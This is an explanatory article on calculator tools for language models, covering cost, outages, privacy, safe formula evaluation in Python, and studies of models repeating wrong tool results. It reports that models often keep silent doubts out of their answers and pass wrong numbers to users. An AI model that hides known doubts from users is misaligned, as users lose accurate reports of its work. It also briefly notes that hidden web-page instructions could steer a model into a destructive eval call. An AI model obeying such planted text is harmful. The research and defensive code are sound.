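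A calculator is well suited to either system. A 1,000-token conversation takes up about 0.16 gigabytes of cache with Qwen3-32B, and the server would have to hold it only for the network trip and a fraction of a millisecond of arithmetic. The long conversations of coding agents are much harder to keep in memory. In *Capture the lifecycle* (2026), their caches took up between 3 and 134 gigabytes with GLM-4.7. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) proposes that slow tools report their progress, so that the server can decide when to free the memory and when to bring the cache back.

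### Making fewer round trips

A model can put independent calls, such as the invoice's three multiplications, into one output. The other four steps have to wait for earlier results, so the calculation only drops from seven round trips to five. In the *DynAMO* measurements, running steps in parallel saved time by overlapping the model's own work, which also causes most of the delay in a calculator call.

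Putting the whole calculation into one program saves more. Suppose each of the poster's four calls takes 30 tokens and returns 10, and a single program takes 60, with the same 1,000-token conversation and γ as before. If the server loses the cache at every pause, the four calls and the answer take about 5,724 units and the program takes 2,254, a saving of 61%. If it keeps the cache, the totals are 1,364 and 1,194, a saving of 12%. Combining short calls therefore saves little computing time when the server keeps the cache, though each call still adds a network trip.

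A program that calls other tools itself saves tokens by keeping their results out of the conversation. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that average use on complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. Those tasks involve large amounts of retrieved text, which a program can filter before the model reads it. A calculator returns one short number, so there is almost nothing to filter.

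Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to everyday arithmetic. It used a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which each turn needed one or two tool calls. Letting Claude call the tools from a program left the scores unchanged and raised the cost by about 8%, because starting the container and writing the program cost more than the few avoided round trips saved. For a single product such as 47,323 × 19,223, an ordinary calculator call is cheaper.

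## Where the calculation runs: outages, changes and private data

Running the calculator close to the model shortens the wait for a result. The location also determines who can switch the calculator off, who can change it and who sees the numbers. A calculation can run on a third party's service, such as the one Wolfram's company offers. It can also run in the model provider's *sandbox*, an isolated environment where a program cannot reach the rest of the computer, or in a local tool on the developer's machine.

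| Where it runs | Who can stop it | Who can change it | Who sees the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party's service | The third party and its suppliers | The third party | The third party |
| Model provider's sandbox | The model provider and its suppliers | The model provider | The model provider |
| Local tool | The developer | The developer | The developer |

If the model itself is hosted, its provider also sees the user's question in all three cases.

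### How much downtime a tool adds

A delegated calculation needs the model and the tool to be working at the same time. If their failures are independent, the chance that both work is the product of their availabilities. A model available 99.9% of the time and a tool available 99.5% of the time give

0.999 × 0.995 = 0.994

A year has 8,760 hours, so the pair fails for about 52 hours a year, against 9 for the model alone. Assuming that the outages are independent makes little difference to this total. If the two never failed at the same time, it would be 53 hours, and if every model outage fell within a tool outage, it would be 44. In each case, the tool causes most of the downtime because it is less reliable than the model.

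Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% uptime for the Claude API over the 90 days to 26 August, which is nearly 12 hours of downtime. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs between December 2025 and March 2026, but this is an average over all models, customers and types of error, so individual customers may see a different figure. At 99.46%, a model alone would be down for 47 hours a year, and adding the 99.5% tool would raise that to 91 hours.

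Independent failures matter much more when one calculator is a backup for another. Two hosted calculators, each available 99.5% of the time, would both be down for only 13 minutes a year if their failures were independent. But services that look separate often share suppliers. On 23 July 2026, a fault at one infrastructure provider caused errors for some users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its file features over almost seven hours (OpenAI, 2026). A calculator inside the harness is a better backup because it fails only when the harness does, and then the model can't answer anyway.

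### Two outages in 2026

On 14 February 2026, Anthropic released a code change at about 06:30 UTC that made API requests using its code-execution tool fail. The change had reached only one of two services that had to match. According to Anthropic's *Issues with Code Execution Tool* (2026), the company posted its first public notice at 16:13 and a fix at 16:39. The problem lasted about ten hours, which is more downtime than 99.9% availability allows in a year, although Anthropic did not report what share of requests failed.

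The requests themselves returned errors, so a developer probably had to resend the question without the tool to get an answer. The public notice came almost ten hours after the fault began. A harness can find such a fault much sooner by sending a test calculation every few minutes.

A third party's outage can last longer, and the model provider can do little about it. In November, Claude's tools for searching Microsoft 365 mail and calendars returned errors for many requests over more than 24 hours. Anthropic (2026) traced the errors to a fault at Microsoft and had to wait for Microsoft to repair it.

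### Tools that change or disappear

A tool can also disappear permanently. ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark, tested models on thousands of real web APIs. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write a test call for each API, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Some failed because the API no longer worked or refused the benchmark's access key. Others failed because of errors in the benchmark's copy of the documentation, so the figure overstates how far the APIs had decayed. The changes were still large enough to make the benchmark unreliable. When Guo and colleagues repeated the original tests months after its release, every method they tried scored lower than before.

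*StableToolBench* replaced ToolBench's live APIs with a virtual server. The server first looks for a stored response to the same call, then tries the real API, and finally has GPT-4 Turbo invent a plausible response from the API's documentation. Stored responses suit a calculator very well, because the product of 47,323 × 19,223 never changes. Invented responses would be useless for arithmetic, because a language model would be guessing the product that the calculator was supposed to supply. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), a follow-up that simulates more than 7,000 APIs, also reports that many tools failed in ToolBench's published test runs.

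Tools that models reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also fail and change. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, tested publicly listed MCP servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also compared the first and latest versions of 515 servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study, reports an even faster loss, with 193 of 464 servers unreachable about three days after the researchers had confirmed them. Many of those were temporary installations on shared hosting, so a commercial mathematics service should last much longer.

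A modified tool can cause errors while still working. Liu and colleagues had language models rewrite the tools on 123 servers to imitate real updates, and tested 12 models on the same tasks before and after the changes. GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the harm, while removing redundant tools made little difference.

Model providers also change their tools, usually with notice. OpenAI replaced its Assistants API, which had its own code interpreter, with a newer interface and scheduled the old one to shut down on 26 August 2026, as its *Assistants Code Interpreter* explains. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* warns that older versions may not work with newer models. Moving from the first version to a current one also changes the format of the results, so a harness that reads them needs new code.

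### Retry, answer unaided or decline

A harness needs a plan for when the tool does not respond, and the first option is to retry. This is safe for arithmetic because repeating a multiplication does no harm, whereas sending a payment twice would. Anthropic's tool returns error codes that show when a retry makes sense. After `unavailable` or `too_many_requests`, the harness can wait briefly and send the same call again, but after `invalid_tool_input` the model has to write a different one. Retrying helps with faults that last seconds but would not have helped during most of the February outage, so the harness should stop after two or three attempts.

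The second option is to let the model answer without the tool and tell the user that it did. The harness should add that notice itself, because it can reliably detect whether the call succeeded. The third option is to decline to answer.

The choice between answering and declining depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Let p be the model's unaided accuracy, R the value of a correct answer and W the cost of a wrong one. If declining is worth nothing, answering is better when

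p × R > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (R + W)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong payslip does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model needs 90% accuracy. On long multiplications, GPT-5 meets that threshold with long reasoning (97.8%) but not with minimal reasoning (14.2%).

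A 2024 competition for systems that answer questions from web pages used the equal weighting, with points for correct answers, none for "I don't know" and negative points for wrong answers. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid RAG System with Comprehensive Enhancement on Complex Reasoning*, built an entry that declined 56.3% of questions on the public test set. It got 29.7% right and 13.9% wrong, and scored 15.8. The organisers' comparable baseline answered nearly everything, got 25.4% right and 72.1% wrong, and scored −46.6. Most of the improvement came from replacing wrong answers with no answer.

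### What a payroll calculation reveals

Suppose a payroll clerk asks a chatbot: "Maria Keller's full-time salary is 58,400 a year and she works 80% of full-time hours. What is her monthly pay after 24.5% tax?" The answer is 2,939.47. A call to an outside calculator can send out more than the figures:

- *The numbers*, which are 58,400, 80% and 24.5%.
- *Their labels*, such as arguments named `annual_salary` and `tax_rate`. Programs carry labels too, because models choose descriptive variable names. The bakery program in an earlier section used `loaves_baked`, and a payroll program might begin with `maria_keller_salary = 58400`.
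- *The surrounding text*. A service that accepts questions in ordinary language may receive the whole sentence, including the name. A model with a code interpreter may also work on an uploaded spreadsheet that lists every other employee.

The calculator needs only the numbers, so the model can send `58400 * 0.8 * (1 - 0.245) / 12`. The harness can enforce this by accepting a single formula and rejecting any call that contains letters. The service then receives what looks like a salary, without any indication of whose it is.

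A calculation can reveal medical information even if it contains only numbers. A common estimate of kidney function subtracts the patient's age from 140, multiplies by weight, and divides by 72 times the level of creatinine in the blood. For a 67-year-old man who weighs 81 kilograms, the call might be `(140 - 67) * 81 / (72 * 1.4)`, which gives 58.7. Anyone who knows the formula can read his age, weight and creatinine level from the call. These numbers may not identify him without a name, but a small clinic that sends one such call per appointment gives the service much more data to match with other records.

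### How long providers keep the data

Hosted code execution leaves copies of the data with the provider. Anthropic keeps the data in a container, including uploaded files and program output, for up to 30 days. Files that a program creates for download stay until the developer deletes them. The `expires_at` field in the response shows a time well before the 30-day limit, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the data is deleted within minutes.

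Some organisations arrange *zero data retention*, under which Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists code execution as an exception to this arrangement. Anthropic also marks the tool as not eligible for use under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, so US hospitals can't use it for patient records.

OpenAI keeps a container's data only until the container has been idle for 20 minutes. But the program is also part of the model's response, and OpenAI stores responses from its main interface for at least 30 days by default. Maria Keller's salary could therefore remain in the stored response long after the container is gone. OpenAI also keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Developers can turn off response storage, and approved customers can have their content left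 out of the logs. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer agrees.

Neither company's rules bind a third party. OpenAI states that when its models call an outside MCP server, that server's own retention policy applies to the data. A developer who uses a hosted model with a third party's calculator therefore has two policies to check.

The policies can change too. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced retention terms for its Mythos-class models that affected organisations with zero data retention. Under these terms, Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

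### Keeping numbers out of the model's context

Letting a program call other tools directly protects privacy as well as saving tokens. The program can add up the salaries of 300 employees and print only the total, so the model never reads the individual salaries. Anthropic describes this approach in an article on combining code execution with MCP, along with a stricter one in which the harness replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders before the model sees them. When the model passes a placeholder to another tool, the harness puts the real value back.

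If the program runs in the provider's sandbox, the salaries never enter the model's text, but they are still on the provider's computers and fall under the 30-day rule. They stay private only if the program also runs on the developer's machine.

Keeping numbers from the model also makes mistakes harder to notice. Printing intermediate values, as suggested for the poster calculation, would put the salaries back into the conversation. Instead, the program can check the results itself and stop if any monthly payment is negative or above a set limit. Its error message should give the row number but not the salary.

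### Evaluating formulas safely

A local calculator has its own security problem. The shortest way to evaluate a text formula in Python is the built-in function `eval`, which runs any Python expression. A call that contains a command to delete files would therefore delete them. A model could write such a call by mistake, or because a web page it had read contained hidden instructions.

The *Tool Augmentation* guide for LMQL, a programming language for prompting models, builds a calculator on `eval` and warns against using it in production. The calculator's second version first removes every character except digits, brackets, the decimal point and the signs + − * /. This blocks most attacks and correctly turns 80,000 into 80000. But it also turns `2^10` into `210`, `sqrt(16)` into `(16)` and `1.5e6` into `1.56`, and the calculator then returns a wrong number without an error.

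The filter also lets `9**9**9` through, because two asterisks mean a power in Python. The result has about 370 million digits. In *ast.literal_eval() doesn't do what the documentation says*, Brandl (2014) used this expression to show how a simple evaluator can consume almost unlimited time and memory.

Yuan and colleagues ran their model's expressions with `eval` in the competition, and recommend either a sandbox or Python's `ast.literal_eval` for better security. However, `literal_eval` does not work as a calculator. It reads values such as numbers and lists, but according to Python's documentation it cannot evaluate expressions "involving operators or indexing". Given `47323 * 19223`, it raises an error. Early versions of Python 3 did accept `1+1`, according to a report on Python's bug tracker, because the function needed the plus sign to read complex numbers such as `2+3j`. Storchaka (2018),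 in *ast.literal_eval supports non-literals in Python 3*, announced a stricter version. Later editions of the Python documentation also dropped the word "safely" from the function's description.

A safer calculator reads the formula without running it, and then carries out only the operations on a short list:

```
import ast, operator
from decimal import Decimal

OPS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
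       ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def calculate(text):
    if len(text) > 200:
        raise ValueError("formula too long")

    def value(node):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
            return Decimal(ast.get_source_segment(text, node))
        if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPS:
            return OPS[type(node.op)](value(node.left), value(node.right))
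        if isinstance(node, ast.UnaryOp) and isinstance(node.op, ast.USub):
            return -value(node.operand)
        raise ValueError("use only numbers, brackets and + - * /")

    return value(ast.parse(text, mode="eval").body)
```

`ast.parse` turns the formula into a tree of numbers and operations, and `value` evaluates it from the bottom up. Anything not on the list, including a function name, `2^10` or `9**9**9`, raises an error that the harness can send back to the model. `Decimal` reads each number from the original text, which avoids the binary rounding errors described earlier. It keeps 28 significant digits by default, enough for the 24-digit product in the earlier example. A developer who allows powers should also limit the exponent.

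A code interpreter has to run whatever program the model writes, so it needs a sandbox rather than such a short list. Anthropic's sandbox has five gigabytes of memory, a time limit and no internet access, and programs inside it can't reach other containers. Developers can make their own, but Anthropic says that building and maintaining one is complex. Running the programs on the developer's machine is simpler but exposes that machine to whatever the model writes.

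### What a local calculator fixes

For ordinary arithmetic, a local calculator removes most of these drawbacks. With the availabilities used above, it cuts downtime from 52 hours a year to the 9 hours when the model is down. No outside company can withdraw or alter the tool, although a Python update still can, as happened with `1+1`. A new model can also make faulty calls to an unchanged tool, as when newer Claude models added nonexistent fields to the calls Ronacher inspected.

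The gain in privacy is smaller if the model is hosted. The third party no longer sees Maria Keller's salary, and no container keeps a copy. But the model's provider still receives her name and pay, because the clerk typed them into the question. The provider also receives the result, because the harness sends it back so that the model can finish its answer.

The harness can prevent this by replacing the name with "Employee 1" and the salary with a label such as `salary_1` before it sends the question. The model then writes `salary_1 * 0.8 * (1 - 0.245) / 12`, and the harness fills in the salary, calculates the result locally and inserts it into the reply. The clerk sees the full answer, while the provider sees only the labels, the working hours and the tax rate. However, the harness has to recognise every private detail in the question, which is easier with a fixed payroll form than with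 free text. If the developer runs an open model on their own machine, no private data goes to a provider, but the developer then has to keep the model running too, and a small model is more likely to write a faulty call.

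## Checking the returned number and the reasoning built on it

Even a local calculator can return a wrong number without an error message. A careless filter can turn `2^10` into `210`, a JSON reader can round off the last digits of a long product, and the model can swap two digits in the call. The harness can detect an outright tool failure and follow a plan for it, but a plausible wrong number looks like any other result, so it reaches the user unless the model or a separate check catches it. A correct number can also lead to a poor answer if the model gives it instead of an argument it should have made.

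### How often models repeat a wrong result

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a Python interpreter that returned wrong numbers. Their 300 problems had 50 each of additions, multiplications, divisions, remainders, logarithms and powers. One asks for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5. The model wrote a program, the interpreter ran it, and the harness then replaced every number o in the output with

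o′ = s × o × r or o′ = s × o / r, where r = 1 + p/100

Here s is 1 or −1, and half of the problems got the wrong sign. In the main test, p was between 1 and 100, with about half of the values below 10. In a second version, p was between 101 and 10,000, so a result could be about 100 times too large or too small.

The *adoption rate* is how often a model repeats a wrong tool result in its final answer. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool, which here meant in at least two of three attempts. The override rate is a better measure of misplaced reliance, because a model that can't do a calculation has little basis for rejecting the number it receives. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) uses the term tool-memory conflict for cases where a model's answer with tools differs from its answer without them.

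| Model | Correct without tool | Adoption, errors up to a factor of 2 | Adoption, larger errors | Override, errors up to a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 91.1% | 19.2% | 9.8% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 37.9% | 20.4% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 40.1% | 49.1% |
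| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 58.0% | 52.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 54.7% | 60.2% |
| Average of all 14 | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

On average, the models solved 85.3% of the problems unaided, yet they repeated 35.5% of the wrong results that the tool returned. When the errors were larger, they still repeated 24.5%. They gave up correct answers 33.5% of the time, almost as often as they adopted wrong results overall, so being able to do a calculation did little to stop them from accepting a wrong result. Muse Glimmer and GPT-5.4 nano solved about as many problems as each other without a tool, but nano was 12 times as likely to repeat a wrong result.

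Models were much better at rejecting a wrong sign than a wrong size. In the main test they adopted 14.7% of wrong results with the sign reversed and 56.3% of those with the correct sign. Few real calculator faults would flip a sign, so the average of 35.5% probably understates how often a model would adopt an ordinary error.

The adoption rate also varied by type of calculation. It was 13.0% for addition, 15.8% for remainders, 36.6% for division, 42.7% for multiplication, 48.0% for powers and 57.1% for logarithms. Half of the wrong results kept the sign of the correct answer, which is close to the rate for powers. A positive number raised to a power is never negative, so the models may have accepted most of the positive results and rejected most of the negative ones. A logarithm can be negative, and GPT-OSS-120B repeated the wrong result on every logarithm, whatever its sign.

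Two features of the test limit how well its results apply to a deployed system. The prompt told the models to use the tool, and a prompt that let them choose whether to use it might have produced lower rates. The test also altered the output of the models' own programs, while many real errors start with a wrong call. A model that misread 47,323 as 47,332 when it wrote the call could misread it again when it checked the result.

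The arithmetic test also did not include the largest commercial models. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 only on web search, with 90 questions. These models adopted 49% to 59% of the false answers planted in the search results, and their override rates were between 33% and 40%. Those figures don't show how the large models would do on arithmetic, because the 14 smaller models did much worse on search, with an average adoption rate of 68.0%, than on calculations.

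Within a model family, the larger versions usually adopted fewer wrong results. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite for a different tool, a neural network that classifies the points of a graph. Among Qwen2.5 models that could use the tool at all, agreement with it rose from 60% in the smallest to 98% in the largest, which had 7 billion parameters. This result may not carry over to calculators, because the classifier is often wrong by nature and a model has no simple way to check its answers.

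### Word problems and numbers supplied by the user

Yang and colleagues also ran seven models on 871 problems from GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems that Gao and colleagues had rewritten with large numbers. The models repeated 21.5% of the wrong results, and the override rate was 21.4%. The harness never reversed a sign in this test, so the 21.5% should be compared with the 56.3% adoption rate on single calculations where the sign was also kept. The models therefore repeated wrong results much less often on word problems. One possible reason is that most of the answers are whole numbers, while a result that is a few percent off usually has a fractional part. The models still differed widely, from 1.7% for Gemma-4-12B to 36.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

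Wrong tool results lowered accuracy more when a task combined tools. In 54 tasks, six models had to look up a fact, find the matching value in a table and calculate with it. They got more than 98% of the answers right when both tools returned correct results. When both returned wrong results, accuracy fell to 26.2% with one kind of lookup tool and 19.8% with the other.

Models repeat a wrong number far more often when it comes from a tool. For six of the models, Yang and colleagues also put the altered result into the user's message or under a heading that read "Context". The models adopted the number 40.2% of the time when it came from the interpreter, 1.8% when it came from the user and 3.8% when it appeared under the heading. The source may not explain the whole difference, because the models could run code only in the first case. Presenting calculator results as the user's own figures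 would be a poor remedy anyway. When the numbers were correct, accuracy was 3.2 points lower if the user supplied them, which suggests that the models often did the sum themselves. On harder sums, that would lose the benefit of the calculator.

### Doubts that don't reach the user

A model can express doubt about a result in its reasoning and still report it. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen3 models in cases where they adopted a wrong result from the interpreter. The 30-billion-parameter model mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these cases, and its reasoning contained the correct value in 73.0%. For the 235-billion-parameter model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. The conflict figures probably overstate how often the models identified the error, because they include remarks about formatting and rounding.

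Few of these doubts appeared in the answers. The smaller Qwen model never warned the user in those cases, and the larger one did so in 6.9%. Across all 14 models and both sizes of error, only 119 of the 7,520 answers that repeated a wrong result from the interpreter included a warning, and 74 of those warnings came from DeepSeek V4 Flash. So developers can't rely on the model's final message to reveal an error. The harness can sometimes get a better signal by counting calls, since nearly every model ran more code when the results were wrong.

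*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much models depend on an explicit error to notice a tool failure. Six models worked through tasks such as booking travel or managing files, and one tool in each task failed once. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. The method counts only what a model wrote, so it would miss a change of plan that the model didn't explain.

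### Instructions and other remedies

The cheapest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Yang and colleagues tried three with six of the models, whose average adoption rate was 40.2% without any:

- Comparing the result with the model's own knowledge, the limits of the task and anything it could work out independently lowered the rate to 31.2%.
- Making a substantively different check whenever the result conflicted with these lowered it to 30.4%.
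- Telling the user about conflicting evidence lowered it to 38.6%, a change that may be due to chance.

None of the instructions harmed accuracy when the results were correct. Which instruction worked best depended on the model. The instruction to check cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3%, but GPT-5.4 mini's only from 48.8% to 41.3%. The instruction to compare worked better for mini, lowering its rate to 23.7%. Gemma-4-31B and Muse Glimmer had the lowest initial rates, and these hardly changed. The instruction to check helped most with easy arithmetic. It reduced adoption from 21.6% to 8.0% for addition, but only from 66.6% to 58.7% for logarithms.

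Checking with code was difficult in this test because the harness multiplied every result on a problem by the same factor. A second program that reached the result in a different way would return the same wrong number and seem to confirm it. A calculation with a known answer is a better way to check a suspect tool. If the harness raises every number by 5%, `1 + 1` comes back as 2.1.

Other tests gave mixed results. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models of that time a broken calculator and found that warning them the tool might be wrong often helped a lot. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% when it also reasoned step by step. Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. This did not help two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, which detected 60.6% of the plausible wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with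 it. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction is less effective when the model has to notice an error in the middle of a longer task. The wording may also matter, because the instruction that worked for Yang's team asked for a new calculation instead of a brief check.

Other remedies have achieved less. Yang and colleagues found that, in web search, labelling results as unreliable lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, and several kinds of further training gave small or inconsistent gains. They didn't test either remedy on other tools. For the code interpreter, they tried changing the models' internal state as the models generated text. A simple classifier could tell from that state, almost without error, whether the result a model had accepted was correct. Pushing the state in the direction associated with wrong results lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its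 accuracy on those problems from 23% to 29%. A push four times as strong left the model with 10% accuracy even when the interpreter was correct. The method also needs access to the model's internals.

### Checking 47,323 × 19,223

Suppose the calculator's result is 5% too high, 955,174,530.45 instead of 909,690,029. A model or person who knows only the two factors can check it in several ways.

An upper limit on the product is a more useful check than a rough estimate. The factors are below 47,500 and 19,500, so the product must be below 926,250,000, which rules out 955 million. Rounding both factors down gives an estimate of 47,000 × 19,000 = 893,000,000, but the true product is 1.9% above this and the wrong one is 7.0% above it, and both differences look reasonable.

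*The last digits of a result can reveal an error.* The product of two whole numbers is whole, so the fraction .45 shows that the result is wrong. Both factors end in 3, so the product must end in 9. If the harness had rounded the result to 955,174,530, the final 0 would still show the error.

One way to check a product is to compare remainders after division by 9. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder. The digits of 47,323 add up to 19, which leaves 1, and those of 19,223 add up to 17, which leaves 8, so the product must leave 1 × 8 = 8. The digits of the returned number, 909,690,029, add up to 44, which also leaves 8.

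Each test misses some errors:

| Returned number | Error | Between 893,000,000 and 926,250,000 | Ends in 9 | Leaves 8 after division by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 955,174,530 | 5% too high, then rounded | no | no | no |
| 909,863,036 | call used 47,332 | yes | no | yes |
| 909,790,029 | one digit wrong | yes | yes | no |

Swapping two digits doesn't change their sum, so the remainder test can't detect the faulty call in the second row. The last-digit test does detect it, but wouldn't if the model had swapped two digits in the middle of the number. A random wrong whole number has a one in ten chance of ending in the right digit and a one in nine chance of leaving the right remainder, so about one in 90 would pass both tests.

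Models don't always make such checks well. In *Tools Fail*, Sun and colleagues gave models a checklist that covered the sign, the size, the last digit and then all the digits. The checklist helped most models about as much as the simple warning did. Most were better at spotting a wrong last digit than a wrong digit elsewhere, but all rejected far fewer wrong results once the correct answer exceeded a million, as it does here.

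Ordinary software can do the checking more reliably. If the calculator is a hosted service, the harness can repeat the calculation on the developer's machine. It can also confirm that the numbers in the call appear in the user's question, which catches a wrong input such as 47,332 before the calculator runs. That check works for a plain multiplication but needs exceptions when the user writes numbers as words or the model has to derive one. The harness can also catch copying errors by comparing the number in the model's reply with the one the calculator returned. These checks add almost no delay and use no extra tokens, whereas a second call for every answer adds to the unneeded calls that models already make.

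Software can't check whether the model chose the right formula, for example when one item on the invoice is exempt from tax. Preset limits like those suggested for the payroll program catch some of these errors. For the rest, the reply can show the formula with the total so the user can see what the model calculated.

### Correct results used badly

A solution can also have gaps even when its final number is correct. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied this with competition mathematics, where code can help but a full solution also needs an argument. They gave seven models 1,000 problems, with and without a code interpreter. GPT-5 then compared the solutions, but only for problems with a correct final answer. It scored each pair for faulty logic, unsupported assumptions, unsuitable strategies and calculation errors, and chose the solution with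 fewer errors.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, with tool | Judge preferred solution without tool | Judge preferred solution with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% | 45.4% |
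| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% | 47.6% |

Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the interpreter, but the judge slightly preferred the reasoning written without it, by 52.4% to 47.6%. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4, whose solutions the judge clearly preferred with the tool, and o4-mini, whose solutions were almost level. These two models also gained the most accuracy, 12.5 and 19.3 points. For the other five, the tool added little accuracy, and the judge preferred the solutions without it 55.3% of the time on average.

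One of the problems asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two numbers plus the product of another two equals the product of the remaining two. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that tried the possible pairings for many starting numbers. The program found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and the model concluded that these were probably the only ones. The answer is correct, but testing many starting numbers can't rule out a set that starts at a larger number.

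A short argument fills the gap. If the smallest number is n, the two products on one side add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2, and the product on the other side is at most (n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20. The two sides can be equal only if n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. A program that tries the six remaining cases then completes the proof, because the model has shown that no larger n can work.

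With the interpreter, the models made fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic, but nearly all of them made more errors of logic, assumption and strategy. A smaller share of their solutions was error-free.

The gap generally widened as the models made more calls. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped the solutions by number of calls (up to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more). As calls increased, the judge more often preferred the solution without the tool, and the solutions written with the tool skipped more steps of the reference solution. The trend sometimes reversed in the highest group, which contained few solutions. Code length and structure didn't explain the trend, but problem difficulty might, since harder problems probably need more calls and are also harder to prove. Claude Opus 4 used the interpreter on 99.8% of the problems and still did better with it in the judge's view, so frequent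 use does not always mean weaker reasoning.

Two remedies partly worked with GPT-4.1. Telling the model to treat code results only as hints produced solutions that the judge preferred to the ordinary tool-assisted ones 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model on pairs of better and worse solutions to the same problems raised the preference to 58.2% and accuracy to 27.6%.

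These findings matter less for an invoice or a payslip than for homework help, engineering or research, where the reader may need to follow the argument. Someone who wants a total needs the right formula and an exact result, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues do not count using code for precise calculation as a fault when the model also gives the necessary derivation.

### How far to trust the judge

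These results depend heavily on GPT-5, which also judged its own solutions. The researchers randomised the order in which it saw each pair, which removes one known source of bias, but it could still favour a certain style. A solution that explains each step may look sounder than one that gives an answer found by a program, even when both have the same gap.

The difference is also small for some models. The judge preferred GPT-4.1's solutions without the tool 54.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 solved about 270 problems with the tool, and if the judge compared about that many pairs, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, so this preference could easily be chance. The results for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Opus 4 are too far from 50% to be easily explained by chance, but one favors solutions with the tool and the other favors solutions without it.

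Human checks of the judge, GPT-5, covered other questions. GPT-5 had also selected the problems, and both human annotators agreed with 76.2% of its selections in a sample of 40. Two of the researchers then read 10 high-risk solutions from each model and found that code had replaced reasoning in 54.3% of them. They had picked solutions that already looked bad on every other measure, so the percentage doesn't measure how common the problem is.

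The other two measures also have weaknesses. Counting the reference solution's steps that are missing from an answer penalises a valid proof that takes another route. A model trained to grade individual steps gave GPT-4.1 mini 93.0% and GPT-5 57.5% without tools, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. On average, all three measures showed worse reasoning with the tool, which makes the finding more credible than any one measure would. A blind comparison, in which mathematicians judged a sample of solution pairs without knowing which solution used the tool, would be stronger evidence.

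### A test with three conditions

A developer can measure these effects by running the same questions with no calculator, a correct one and one that returns wrong numbers.

1. Collect about 300 questions like those that users will ask, and work out the answers with exact arithmetic. With 300 questions, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most 2.9 points.
2. Run the model without the calculator three times per question, and note which questions it gets right at least twice.
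3. Run it with the correct calculator, and keep the rest of the prompt the same.
4. Run it again with a calculator that changes its results. Use errors that could really occur, such as a wrong digit, a lost decimal point or a result that is 5% too high, and keep the error the same if the model repeats the call.
5. Count how often the model repeats the wrong number, how often it does so on the questions noted in step 2, and how often it warns the user.
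6. Repeat step 4 with the harness's own checks switched on.

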